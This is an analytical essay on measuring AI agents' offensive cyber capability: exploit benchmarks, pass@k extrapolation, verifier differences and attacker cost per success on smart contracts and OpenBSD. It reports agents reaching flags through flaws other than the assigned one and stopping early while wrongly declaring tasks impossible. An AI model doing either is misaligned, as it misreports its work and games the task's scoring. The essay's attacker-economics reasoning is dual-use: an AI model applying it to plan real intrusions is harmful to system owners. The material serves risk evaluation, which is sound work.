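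A benchmark that counts only crashes would make GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview look fairly close, at 27 and 37. In the top tier, which requires running code, the gap is 18 to 0. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, plots the average share of flags each model earns, which can also mislead. An agent that earned all nine flags in the three lowest tiers on every flaw would score 56% without getting past the sandbox.

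Lee and Brumley designed their checks to resist lucky or rehearsed answers. To test whether an exploit can read memory, the grader places a random value in memory and checks whether the exploit can return it. It runs this test three times, with a new random value each time, and gives credit only if the exploit passes all three. If a guess passes one round with probability 0.1 and the rounds are independent, it passes all three with probability 0.001. In the main experiment, 429 submitted programs contained a fixed memory address that the agent had leaked or guessed, and none earned credit.

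This strictness matters because an agent can submit as often as it likes within an attempt and keeps every flag it has earned. The exponent in the false-pass formula is therefore the number of submissions, which may be far larger than the number of attempts. However, the grader also gives no credit to an exploit that works one time in three. Such an exploit might be enough for an attacker who can retry freely, so this check may understate the risk from that attacker.

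A crash is also not a necessary step. Flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while a page runs, often make it produce wrong code without causing a memory error at that moment. Lee and Brumley found that these flaws rarely cause crashes and that sanitizers miss them. An evaluator who requires a crash will score a correct finding of this kind as a failure.

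Failing to reach a tier is weaker evidence about an agent's ability than reaching it, because the agent may have stopped too early. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave agents up to 2,000 turns on ExploitBench, and most gave up long before using them. On the 21 flaws where Mythos Preview had run code in ExploitBench's reported results, MiMo-V2.6-Pro earned an average of 32.4% of the flags across three attempts when it could stop whenever it chose. That rose to 53.3% when the software told it to continue and summarized its earlier work, and to 67.0% when the software also restarted it after repeated attempts to stop and labeled its claims of impossibility as unproven. Agents often declared a capability impossible, and they later achieved it in 10.6% of those cases for one model and 13.7% for the other.

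Even the top tier falls short of a real attack. In a real browser, V8 runs inside another sandbox, so controlling V8 does not give the attacker control of the computer. Lee and Brumley also leave out the later stages of turning the exploit into a deployable attack that evades security software and making it work when the target's exact version is uncertain. They warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks.

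### On-target and off-target exploits

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) checks only the highest level of exploitation, but over a wider range of software. It contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. A captured flag shows that the agent ran code with privileges it should not have had.

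An attempt counts as a success only if it captures the flag by exploiting the assigned flaw. A second AI agent, the judge, reads the record of the attempt and labels the exploit on-target if it used that flaw and off-target if it got in another way. This distinction made a large difference for the two best models.

| Model | Flags captured | On-target successes | Off-target | On-target successes that survived standard defenses |
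|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 | 21 |

In most of the off-target cases that Wang and colleagues examined by hand, the agent found a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. In a few, the agent concluded that the assigned flaw could not be exploited and looked for a new one elsewhere in the program.

Whether to use the on-target figure or the flag count depends on the question. A security team deciding how urgently to patch a particular flaw needs the on-target figure. So does an evaluator comparing models, because otherwise an agent can score by finding an easier way in. An attacker who only wants to get in can use any flaw, so the flag count is closer to their success rate. The flag count can overstate the danger to a well-maintained system, because the benchmark runs old software versions and some of the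 other flaws may be publicly known and patched.

The judge also makes errors. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human labels on 58 attempts, of which 28 were off-target. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the humans every time. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge made two mistakes, accepting an off-target exploit each time, so its f was about 7% on this small sample. The ExploitGym team normally used both judges and sent disagreements to people, but the Mythos Preview results rely on the Claude judge alone. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be off-target, too few to change the comparison with GPT-5.5.

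The main results come from tests with standard defenses switched off, including address randomization and V8's sandbox. The last column of the table shows what happened when the team repeated the successful tasks with defenses on. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because each task had one attempt and an exploit that worked once might not work again. ExploitBench keeps V8's defenses on throughout, so the two sets of results come from different conditions even where the target is the same.

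### Whether the attacker has the same verifier

Pass@k reflects an attacker's chance of success only if the attacker can recognize a successful attempt as well as the benchmark can. The checks described above vary widely in how well an attacker could match them.

**Crash detection.** Anyone with a program's source code can compile it with a sanitizer, but an attacker targeting closed-source software usually has only the finished program and must rely on visible crashes. The Naptime experiments suggest how much a sanitizer can raise scores. Without tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 on the original memory corruption tests and 0.32 after Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer without changing the model or its prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. A pass@k measured with a sanitizer can therefore be well above what an attacker without source code could achieve, by an amount that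 depends on the model.

An attacker hunting for unknown flaws has no patched version to compare against, because nobody has written the patch. This matters little if any flaw will do. The same GLM-5.3 attempts have a success rate of 95% when the goal is to crash the vulnerable version by any route, 85% when it is to pass CyberGym's check, and 79% when it is to reproduce the intended flaw. An attacker who starts from a published patch to open-source software can build both versions and run the same comparison as the benchmark.

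In CyberGym's standard setting, the grader has the patched version of the program and the agent does not. In the test by Ding and Wu, the agent could try any number of inputs on the vulnerable version but had to name one final answer, as CyberGym's leaderboard guidance requires. This is a kind of verified best-of-k within a single attempt, in which the agent picked its answer using a weaker check than the grader's. If the evaluator had counted the attempt as a success whenever any input passed the grader's check, the score would have applied only to an attacker with access to the patched program.

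Captured flags exist only in tests, but they usually stand for something a real attacker could see. Someone who gains control of a server, for example, can run a command and read the reply. For code execution, the benchmark's check is therefore nearly equivalent to the attacker's, provided the test copy matches the real target. ExploitBench also gives the agent extra feedback, as its grader reports which capabilities a submission has demonstrated at each stage. A real attacker would have to build such tests, which is feasible for V8 because its source code is public. Nobody has measured how much this feedback raises an agent's success rate.

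**Flaws that cause no crash.** CyberGym covers only memory-safety flaws that sanitizers can detect, mostly in C and C++ programs. A website flaw may let one customer read another's records while the software runs normally. The attacker can often verify such a flaw by seeing the records on the screen. Other flaws are harder to check automatically because they break a rule that the program's owner never wrote down. For smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, researchers can write such rules into a simulator. But Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the rules they use in *Prompt to Pwn* "only proxies" because they may accept worthless exploits and miss real ones.

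Where neither a visible effect nor a written rule is available, the agent's output is a claim that someone has to assess.

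## Estimate success over many attempts from a limited sample

An attacker who has a copy of the target may be able to make a thousand attempts. Evaluators rarely can, because they have to cover many tasks and several models. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, expect most realistic evaluations of penetration-testing agents to include only a few repeated runs for this reason. The unbiased estimator of pass@k works only for k up to the number of attempts the evaluator made. Any figure for a larger k is an extrapolation that depends on assumptions about how the tasks differ.

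### Why the average success rate misleads

Putting a benchmark's average pass@1 into the formula 1 - (1 - p)^k overestimates pass@k when success rates differ between tasks. Suppose an agent has p = 0.2 on half of the tasks and p = 0 on the other half. Its average pass@1 is 10%, so the formula gives a pass@20 of 1 - 0.9^20, or 88%. The actual pass@20 is 49%, because the agent solves 99% of the tasks in the first half and none in the second. Its pass@k can never exceed 50%, but the formula's estimate approaches 100% as k grows.

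The shortcut overestimates pass@k whenever p differs between tasks. At k = 20, raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 88 percentage points to pass@k, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 11. Tasks with above-average p therefore raise the average pass@k less than tasks with below-average p lower it. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on language-model reasoning, attributes the overestimate to Jensen's inequality, the general rule for curves that bend this way. Chen and colleagues corrected the opposite error, which made estimates for a single task too low.

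The gap can be very large in real data. The agent that Brown and colleagues tested on software-repair tasks solved 15.9% with one attempt and 29.6% with five, where the formula predicts 58%. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, where the formula predicts about 86%.

### Overdispersion and the Silent Failures study

In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Simecek, Cadek and Buran (2026) gave 50 language models ten attempts at each of 50 publicly known flaws, for a total of 25,000 attempts. A model that reports no flaws may have missed one that it would find on the next attempt. The strongest model would find 26.7 of the 50 flaws on average in one pass. Reaching at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more cost $41 with repeated scans by that model,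 but less than $1 with a mix of cheap models.

The study also found substantial overdispersion (κ ≈ 6.8), meaning that the results of repeated attempts varied more than they would if every attempt had the same fixed chance of success. It describes this variation with a Beta-Binomial model, which draws a success chance p from a Beta distribution and then uses that p for all of the attempts. The Beta distribution is defined by its mean and its concentration. If the concentration is high, every p lies close to the mean and the simple formula is nearly right. If it is low, many values of p lie near zero and a few are much higher than the mean.

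The κ in the study is most likely the concentration, because *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses the symbol that way in a simpler model that follows the earlier study. If so, a lower κ means more overdispersion, and 6.8 is not a ratio of variances.

Pass@k under the Beta-Binomial model is 1 minus the chance that k attempts in a row fail:

pass@k = 1 - [β / κ] × [(β + 1) / (κ + 1)] × ... × [(β + k - 1) / (κ + k - 1)]

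where β is κ times the average failure rate. Each bracket is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. With a mean success rate of 10% and κ = 6.8, β is 6.12 and the first attempt fails 90% of the time. After ten failures, the eleventh attempt fails 96% of the time, because a run of failures suggests that this p is one of the low ones. Pass@10 is therefore about 49%, compared with 65% from the simple formula.

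In this example, about a sixth of the values of p are below 1% and about a sixth are above 20%. *Silent Failures* applies the spread to model-flaw pairs, after accounting for the model's abilities and the flaw's difficulty. The same arithmetic works for the spread between a benchmark's tasks, as in the table below, where all three benchmarks have a pass@1 of 10%.

| How p varies between tasks | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
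|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.1 | 65% | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Beta distribution with κ = 6.8 | 49% | 63% | 86% | 97% |
| Half the tasks have p = 0.2, half have p = 0 | 45% | 49% | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows differ by only four points at k = 10 but by 47 points at k = 1,000. An evaluator with ten attempts per task could easily mistake one benchmark for the other.

### What the choice of flaws does to the result

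Simecek, Cadek and Buran chose the 50 flaws because models detected them erratically. That choice excludes flaws that models always find or never find, where retrying doesn't help, so the set shows retrying at its most useful. It also leaves room for a mix of models to help, because some attempts find each flaw. The study is good evidence that a single scan can mislead, but its figures of 26.7 out of 50 and $41 against $1 do not describe vulnerabilities in general.

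HoF-Bench gives an idea of how much the selection of flaws matters. It contains 95 flaws that the security company AISLE found with its own AI analyzer and did not filter for erratic detection. Simecek and colleagues ran ten small or inexpensive models on each flaw, four times with a generated briefing about the code and four times without. Together, the 80 attempts per flaw found 85 of the 95. The cheap models in *Silent Failures* met a target of 45 out of 50, or 90%, which would be 86 flaws here, so no mix of these attempts could have reached it.

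Mixing models still helped on HoF-Bench, but by much less. Twelve passes split across three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes with the strongest model found 65 for $128. The two studies are not directly comparable, because HoF-Bench did not test any frontier models as detectors. Its flaws are also a selected group, since AISLE's analyzer had found all of them. HoF-Bench's authors all worked for or with AISLE.

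However, the selection is not the only source of overdispersion. On HoF-Bench, a Beta-Binomial model predicted the results of repeated passes clearly better than one that gave each pair of AI model and flaw a fixed chance of success. Detection there was also often erratic. Of the combinations of AI model, flaw and briefing condition that succeeded at least once in four passes, 62% did not succeed in all four. Detection can be much steadier on easier material. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of JavaScript code from the security company Snyk, reports that 134 of the 158 known findings that models matched (85%) turned up in all five runs. An evaluator should therefore estimate κ on the benchmark being used rather than borrow 6.8.

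### What zero successes mean

A benchmark usually includes some tasks that the agent never solved, and these matter most for a large k. If an agent fails ten attempts out of ten, the observed success rate is zero, but the true p may be higher. With p = 0.26, ten failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Any higher p would make the result rarer than that, so 26% is the 95% upper bound. For n failures and no successes, the bound is the p that solves

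(1 - p)^n = 0.05

which is close to 3/n once n is larger than about 30. For 0 successes in 100 attempts, it is 3%. These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval for 0 out of 10 reaches 31%, so a published bound should state which kind it is.

Raising both sides of the equation to the power k/n gives the largest pass@k that the failures leave open:

largest pass@k = 1 - 0.05^(k/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on p | Upper bound on pass@10 | Upper bound on pass@100 | Upper bound on pass@1,000 |
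|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

If an attacker can make a thousand attempts, ten or even a hundred failures in testing are almost no evidence of whether they will succeed. Even after a thousand straight failures, an evaluator cannot rule out a 95% chance that an attacker would succeed within a thousand more attempts. Lowering the upper bound on pass@1,000 to 5% would take about 58,000 straight failures.

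The bound is the highest p compatible with the data, and the true p may well be zero. Ten failures are also much more informative when the target allows only one attempt, because the upper bound on the attacker's chance of success is then 26%. Many published zeros come from fewer than ten attempts. ExploitBench, for example, gave each model three attempts per flaw in its main comparison, and three failures are compatible with a p of up to 63%.

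Pooling tasks helps less than it seems to, because it bounds only the average p. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. The 300 failures put an upper bound of 1% on that average. They are compatible with every task having a p of 1%, in which case an attacker with a thousand attempts per task would solve nearly all of them. They are also compatible with one task having a p of 26% and the rest zero, in which case the attacker would solve only one.

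### How success grows with repeated attempts

Most of the evidence on large k comes from studies that made thousands of attempts. Brown and colleagues made as many as 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks and found that pass@k often follows a power law. Under this law, once pass@k is fairly high, each tenfold increase in k divides the unsolved share of the benchmark by about the same factor. The law fit some data poorly, most noticeably for formal proofs.

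Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this power law is puzzling. On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by a constant factor with each added attempt, and this exponential decay is eventually much faster than any power law. They compared the two using results from the Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, but the average over problems followed the power law.

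The explanation lies in the tasks with p close to zero. Attempts soon deal with the easy tasks, after which the average depends on harder and harder ones, and each of these takes longer to yield. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that for large k

unsolved share ≈ C × k^(-b)

when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b - 1), where C and b are constants. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds, so a true power law implies such a density. For a Beta distribution, b is the mean times κ. In the example with a mean of 10% and κ = 6.8, b is 0.68, so ten times as many attempts divide the unsolved share by nearly five. The table above shows roughly this, with the unsolved share falling from 14% at k = 100 to 3% at k = 1,000.

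The power law therefore depends on a particular mix of tasks. If no task is very hard for the agent, pass@k rises faster than a power law, as Schaeffer and colleagues observed for one model whose safeguards failed on every prompt tested. If the agent has no chance of solving some tasks (p = 0), pass@k levels off below 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers include a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to pursue striking patterns. Neither reason guarantees that a new cyber benchmark will follow a power law.

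A power law also makes it easy to mistake slow growth for a plateau. The gain from each added attempt shrinks, so a plot of the score against k on a linear scale looks flat even while the model still solves more tasks with each doubling of k. To show that a score has stopped rising, an evaluator should compare the scores at k, 2k and 4k, and plot k on a logarithmic scale.

### When to extrapolate a curve

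Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested ways of predicting pass@k for k up to 1,000 from a small sample. Their data sets covered programming, mathematics and safeguard testing, each with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. They made predictions from a small part of the data and compared them with results from all of it.

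The usual method, which fits a power law to the average pass@k, predicted poorly, often giving success rates above 100%. One reason is that the values at k = 5 and k = 10 come from the same attempts, so they are not independent. Another is that the power law may hold only at values of k that a small sample does not reach. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a Beta-Binomial model to the number of successes on each task, and its predictions came closest to the measured values across models and data sets.

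They also changed how they allocated attempts. At k = 100, the agent will almost certainly solve a task whether its p is 0.25 or 0.75, so the difference hardly matters. Their procedure therefore gives the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. An evaluator with a fixed budget can do the same, and the extra attempts also tighten the bounds on tasks with no successes.

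Like the unbiased estimator, the Beta-Binomial model assumes that attempts are independent. It also assumes that each task's p is fixed and above zero. This matters more for large k, because the model always predicts that pass@k will approach 100%, even when some tasks are impossible. For the benchmark in which half the tasks have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0, a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance predicts 66% at k = 20 and 98% at k = 1,000, but the true values are 49% and 50%. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction may not match the true pass@k if the Beta distribution does not fit the benchmark.

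A Beta-Binomial forecast of pass@k is reasonable for k somewhat larger than the n attempts made on each task, if the attempts are independent and a fit to half of them predicts the pass@k measured on all of them. For much larger k, pass@k depends on the tasks with no successes, and the data cannot show how many of those are impossible. Schaeffer and colleagues note that n attempts cannot resolve success rates below 1/n. Reporting a range is more honest for such large k. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks at least once in ten attempts each, its pass@1,000 is probably between a little under 40% and 100%, and a fitted curve only suggests where in that range it falls.

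### Where curves flatten

The curve for a benchmark levels off at the share of tasks with p above zero. An evaluator can sometimes find that share by looking at how the agent works. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that derives search rules from past vulnerabilities and uses ordinary software to find code that matches them. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then judges each match. The study ran the same scan ten times on an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library.

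Each of the ten scans reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws, and together they reported 243 distinct ones. Of these, 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. On average, three scans found 75.8% of the 243 and five found 85.7%. A statistical method that uses how often known items recur to estimate how many remain unseen put the total the scanner could find at about 302. By that estimate, further scans would have kept finding new suspected flaws.

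The results for known vulnerabilities were very different. Maintainers later fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, but the rules or the filter had excluded 16 of them before they reached the language model, so p was zero for each of those. The ten scans found four of the remaining five, and a typical scan found one. More scans could have raised recall to at most 5 of 21, or 24%. The curve for suspected flaws gives little information about that limit, and the study did not test whether the additional suspects were real.

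A model's knowledge can set a limit in the same way. None of the Pythia models solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Evaluators can also create a limit by accident. Some of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only by agents with at least 10 million tokens, so under a smaller budget their p is close to zero and extra attempts add almost nothing. Naptime's scores with tools rose little between ten and twenty attempts, but that range is too short to show whether they had reached a limit.

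When one agent's results plateau, an attacker may still make progress by switching to another model. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran a vulnerability scanner twice with each of 24 model configurations. One run found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same configuration found in two runs, depending on the model. Together, the configurations found 265 confirmed security flaws, and the best one, GLM-5.3, found 160 in its two runs. More runs of GLM-5.3 might close some of that gap, but 38 of the flaws were each found by only one model, so an evaluator who estimates a ceiling from a single model may set it too low.

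## Work out the cost of a success and compare it with the payoff

A high pass@1,000 indicates a real danger only if an attacker would pay for a thousand attempts. That depends on the price of an attempt, its chance of success, and what a success is worth to the attacker.

### Cost per success

If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying against a vulnerable target needs 1/p attempts on average. Hence

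cost per success = c / p

Giving up after k attempts does not change the expected cost per success, because it reduces the expected spending and the chance of success in the same proportion.

In an early example, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent the public descriptions of 15 known flaws. An attempt cost $3.52 on average and succeeded 40% of the time, so each success cost $8.80. They compared this with an estimated $25 for half an hour of a human expert's time.

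The $8.80 average cost per success counts repeated successes on easy flaws. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five attempts. Five attempts at every flaw would cost $264 and yield 30 successes, but these would cover only 13 flaws, at about $20 per flaw. An attacker who moved on after the first success at each flaw would pay between $8.80 and $20 per flaw, so the agent's cost advantage over the human is less clear than it looks.

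Often the attacker doesn't know which targets are vulnerable. If only a share v of them is, and the attacker makes one attempt at each, a fraction vp of the attempts succeed. Then

cost per success = c / (vp)

If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds on a vulnerable target with probability p = 0.2, a success costs $10 on average when every target is vulnerable, $33 when 30% are, and $10,000 when one in a thousand is. A sweep of many targets measures only the product vp, where v is the fraction of targets that are vulnerable, so few successes may mean that few targets were vulnerable or that the agent missed most of the flaws.

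The payoff is usually harder to estimate than the cost. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) values an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. A $20,000 search for a flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs $2 per potential victim. For most software, an evaluator has to guess both the profit per victim and the number of victims. Smart contracts require much less guessing because they hold money, and an evaluator can simulate an exploit to measure how much it would take.

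### SCONE-bench

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench in a December 2025 project of Anthropic and MATS, a research training program. The benchmark contains 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the agent gets a local copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment and has 60 minutes to write an exploit.

The verifier checks the agent's simulated account balance, which starts at 1,000,000 native coins (ether or BNB, depending on the blockchain). It runs the agent's exploit on the local copy and accepts it if the balance rises by at least 0.1 coin. The threshold excludes tiny trading profits that don't exploit a flaw. An attacker can run the same check because the blockchain is public, so pass@k should be close to verified best-of-k here.

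The check does not prove that a real attacker would collect the money. A million ether is worth well over a billion dollars, and few attackers start with that much. They can sometimes borrow large sums within a single transaction, but that depends on the exploit. The local copy also has no rivals who might take the money first.

Ten models each attempted all 405 contracts. Under the Best@8 rule, which keeps a model's best result from eight attempts, they together exploited 207 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. This count pools up to 80 attempts per contract, so it is not any single model's pass@8.

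The $550.1 million total can't show whether the attacks would be profitable. Every contract in the benchmark was vulnerable, so v was 1. An attacker searching the whole blockchain would also have to pay for attempts on contracts with no flaw. Xiao and colleagues make the same point and report the total as revenue only.

### Where the money is

Some models may have seen accounts of the older thefts during training, so the researchers separately analyzed contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million in total. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of that value, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each.

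Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the FPC contract and GPT-5 took $1.12 million. Opus 4.5 took more because it also drained other pools of money that had the same flaw. Pass@k counts each result as one success. But FPC accounts for about 95% of the $3.7 million that Opus 4.5 took from contracts exploited after its training data ended, so a ranking by revenue depends largely on one task.

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) found a similar concentration of payoffs. Its agent, A1, exploited 26 of 36 contracts that attackers had previously robbed, for a total of $9.33 million. One contract supplied 92% of that total, and five of the 26 successes earned almost nothing.

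Multiplying a success rate by the average payoff gives a poor forecast when the average depends on one or two cases, so an evaluator should report the median payoff and the largest few payoffs next to the total.

### What extra attempts add

The SCONE-bench study found that extra attempts add less to total revenue for recent models than for models from a year earlier. The researchers attribute this to newer models reaching their best result in fewer attempts. A small k then captures most of what a model can do on these tasks. Payoffs are concentrated in some of the contracts tested, so the comparison mainly reflects how soon each model fully exploited the richest ones.

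Gervais and Zhou's results give a rough price for the second attempt. Their strongest model, OpenAI's o3-pro, cost $3.59 per attempt, or about $129 for one attempt at each of the 36 contracts. It exploited 18 contracts in the first round, at about $7 each. The second round cost the same but added only five more, at about $26 each. Many of its successes were on contracts that the agent had already exploited.

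### A sweep of new contracts

To measure profit, Xiao and colleagues ran agents on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025, keeping those that implemented a standard type of token, had traded in September, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges.

| | Benchmark | Sweep |
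|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 405, all exploited in the past | 2,849, with no known flaws |
| Attempts per contract | Eight by each of ten models | One by GPT-5 |
| Vulnerable contracts exploited | 207 | 2 |
| Simulated revenue | $550.1 million | $3,694 |
| Profit | Unknown | $218 |

The GPT-5 sweep cost $3,476, or $1.22 per attempt. Two of the 2,849 attempts succeeded, so vp is about 0.07% and c/(vp) is $1,738 per vulnerable contract. Each success brought in $1,847 on average, for a profit of $109. The average return per attempt was about $1.30.

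GPT-5's profit was so small that a model finding the same two flaws at a 7% higher cost would have lost money. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500, so GPT-5 would also have lost money if it had missed the smaller one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found flaws worth the same total amount, but the cost figures cover only GPT-5, which had the lower price.

Two successes are too few to estimate the cost precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the average number of flaws found in similar sweeps runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the cost per vulnerable contract could be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000. The sweep shows that a profit is possible, but not that an attacker could count on one.

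A second attempt at every contract would probably have lost money. It could only find flaws that the first attempt missed, so it would cost the same but have only (1 - p) times the expected revenue, where p is the chance that GPT-5 finds a given flaw in one attempt. With similar payoffs, the second attempt would break even only if p were below about 6%. Above that, k = 1 is the most economical choice for this sweep.

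Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall. Better filters would skip more of the contracts that aren't vulnerable and so raise v. A filter that removed half of the contracts without losing either flaw would halve the cost per vulnerable contract to $869. They also found that the median number of text tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. The cost of a sweep may fall more slowly, because that figure covers only successful attempts and nearly all of the money in the sweep was spent on attempts that found nothing.

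### When to give up on a target

A failed attempt is evidence that the target has no flaw the agent can exploit, so each failure makes the next attempt less worthwhile. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and the attacker thinks the target has a 30% chance of being exploitable. If it is exploitable, each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding.

Imagine 1,000 such targets, of which 300 are exploitable. One attempt at each succeeds on 60 of them. The other 940 attempts fail, 240 of them on exploitable targets. After one failure, the chance that a target is exploitable is therefore 240/940, or 25.5%, and a second attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 25.5%, or 5.1%. If the second attempt fails too, 192 exploitable targets remain among 892, or 21.5%. In general,

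chance of being exploitable after n failures = v(1 - p)^n / [v(1 - p)^n + 1 - v]

The expected return on the next attempt is this chance times p times the payoff. The attacker should continue as long as that return exceeds the $2 cost.

| Failures so far | Chance that the target is exploitable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected return if success pays $100 | Expected return if success pays $10,000 |
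|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 6.0% | $6.00 | $600 |
| 1 | 25.5% | 5.1% | $5.11 | $511 |
| 2 | 21.5% | 4.3% | $4.30 | $430 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 3.6% | $3.60 | $360 |
| 6 | 10.1% | 2.0% | $2.02 | $202 |
| 7 | 8.2% | 1.6% | $1.65 | $165 |
| 27 | 0.10% | 0.021% | $0.02 | $2.07 |
| 28 | 0.08% | 0.017% | $0.02 | $1.66 |

If success pays $100, the seventh attempt is barely worth making, with an expected return of $2.02. The eighth would have an expected return of $1.65, so the attacker stops after seven failures. If success pays $10,000, the attacker stops after 28. Pass@7 therefore describes the first attacker and pass@28 the second, even though the agent and target are the same.

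The cutoff changes little with the payoff. A payoff 100 times larger adds only 21 attempts, because each failure cuts the odds that the target is exploitable by a fifth. Misjudging the payoff by a factor of two shifts k by about three.

The average cost per success rises the longer an attacker keeps trying each target. It is $33 for an attacker who tries once, $51 for one who stops after seven failures, and $141 for one who stops after 28. The higher average is still worth paying when a success pays $10,000. An attacker with little money and many similar targets does better to try each target once before retrying any, because a first attempt succeeds 6.0% of the time and a second only 5.1%.

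This calculation assumes that p is exactly 0.2 on every exploitable target. If p varies widely, the cutoff for valuable targets can be much higher. Suppose the first attempt still succeeds 6% of the time on average, but p follows the Beta distribution with κ = 6.8 described earlier. The attacker then stops after 14 failures for a $100 payoff and after 2,034 for $10,000. A long run of failures gives less reason to stop here because many targets are very hard but still exploitable. The economic choice of k for valuable targets therefore depends on how many such targets exist.

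On a live target, a failure may also cost the attacker the chance to continue, which lowers the cutoff further.

### The OpenBSD search

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand attempts with Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash an OpenBSD machine, and there were several dozen other findings.

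The attempt that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have predicted which attempt would succeed. An attacker looking for such a flaw would have had to pay for the whole search, which cost up to $20,000, or about 400 times as much as the successful attempt.

If "several dozen" means about 40, the average cost per finding was at most $500. That figure is useful only to someone who values the findings equally, and Carlini and colleagues singled out one as the most critical. They picked it after seeing the results, so the $20,000 is not a reliable price for finding another flaw as serious, and another thousand attempts might find none.

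In the thousand attempts, each agent concentrated on a different file, and Mythos Preview had ranked the files beforehand by how likely they were to contain flaws. The search is therefore closer to a sweep, where c/(vp) applies, than to a pass@1,000 measurement, which repeats one task. Like the filters in the smart-contract sweep, the ranking put money first into the places with the highest v.

The $50 figure may still matter after a flaw becomes public. Someone who knows which file to examine no longer has to pay for the search, so the cost drops toward c/p. It may not fall as far as $50, because one success does not show how often attempts on that file would succeed.

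Carlini and colleagues also report that several hundred attempts on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. Both totals cover the model's runs but not the professional reviewers who check the most severe findings before Anthropic reports them.

### Spending caps

An evaluator can also cap the spending on each attempt. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran agents three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. They then counted every attempt that had spent more than $0.80 as a failure, to see how the agents would have done under a lower cap.

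DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the challenges at $0.80 and 86.4% at $2.10. Its cost per solved challenge rose from $1.03 to $1.45. These costs are higher than the cost per success as defined here, because Kassianik and colleagues divide the spending on all three rounds by the number of challenges solved in an average round. Dividing by all successful attempts gives about $0.34 and $0.48.

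Neither average shows what the extra successes cost. Under the lower cap, 28 of the 117 attempts failed. Raising the cap cost $18.45 more in total and turned 12 of those failures into successes, at $1.54 each, more than four times the average under the lower cap. An attacker would pay that if the prize were worth more than $1.54 and there were no cheaper way to get it. One alternative is to start a failed challenge again under the lower cap. A fresh attempt costs at most $0.80, so it would be cheaper per success if it succeeded more than about half the time. An evaluator can check this by comparing pass@2 at the low cap with pass@1 at the high cap.

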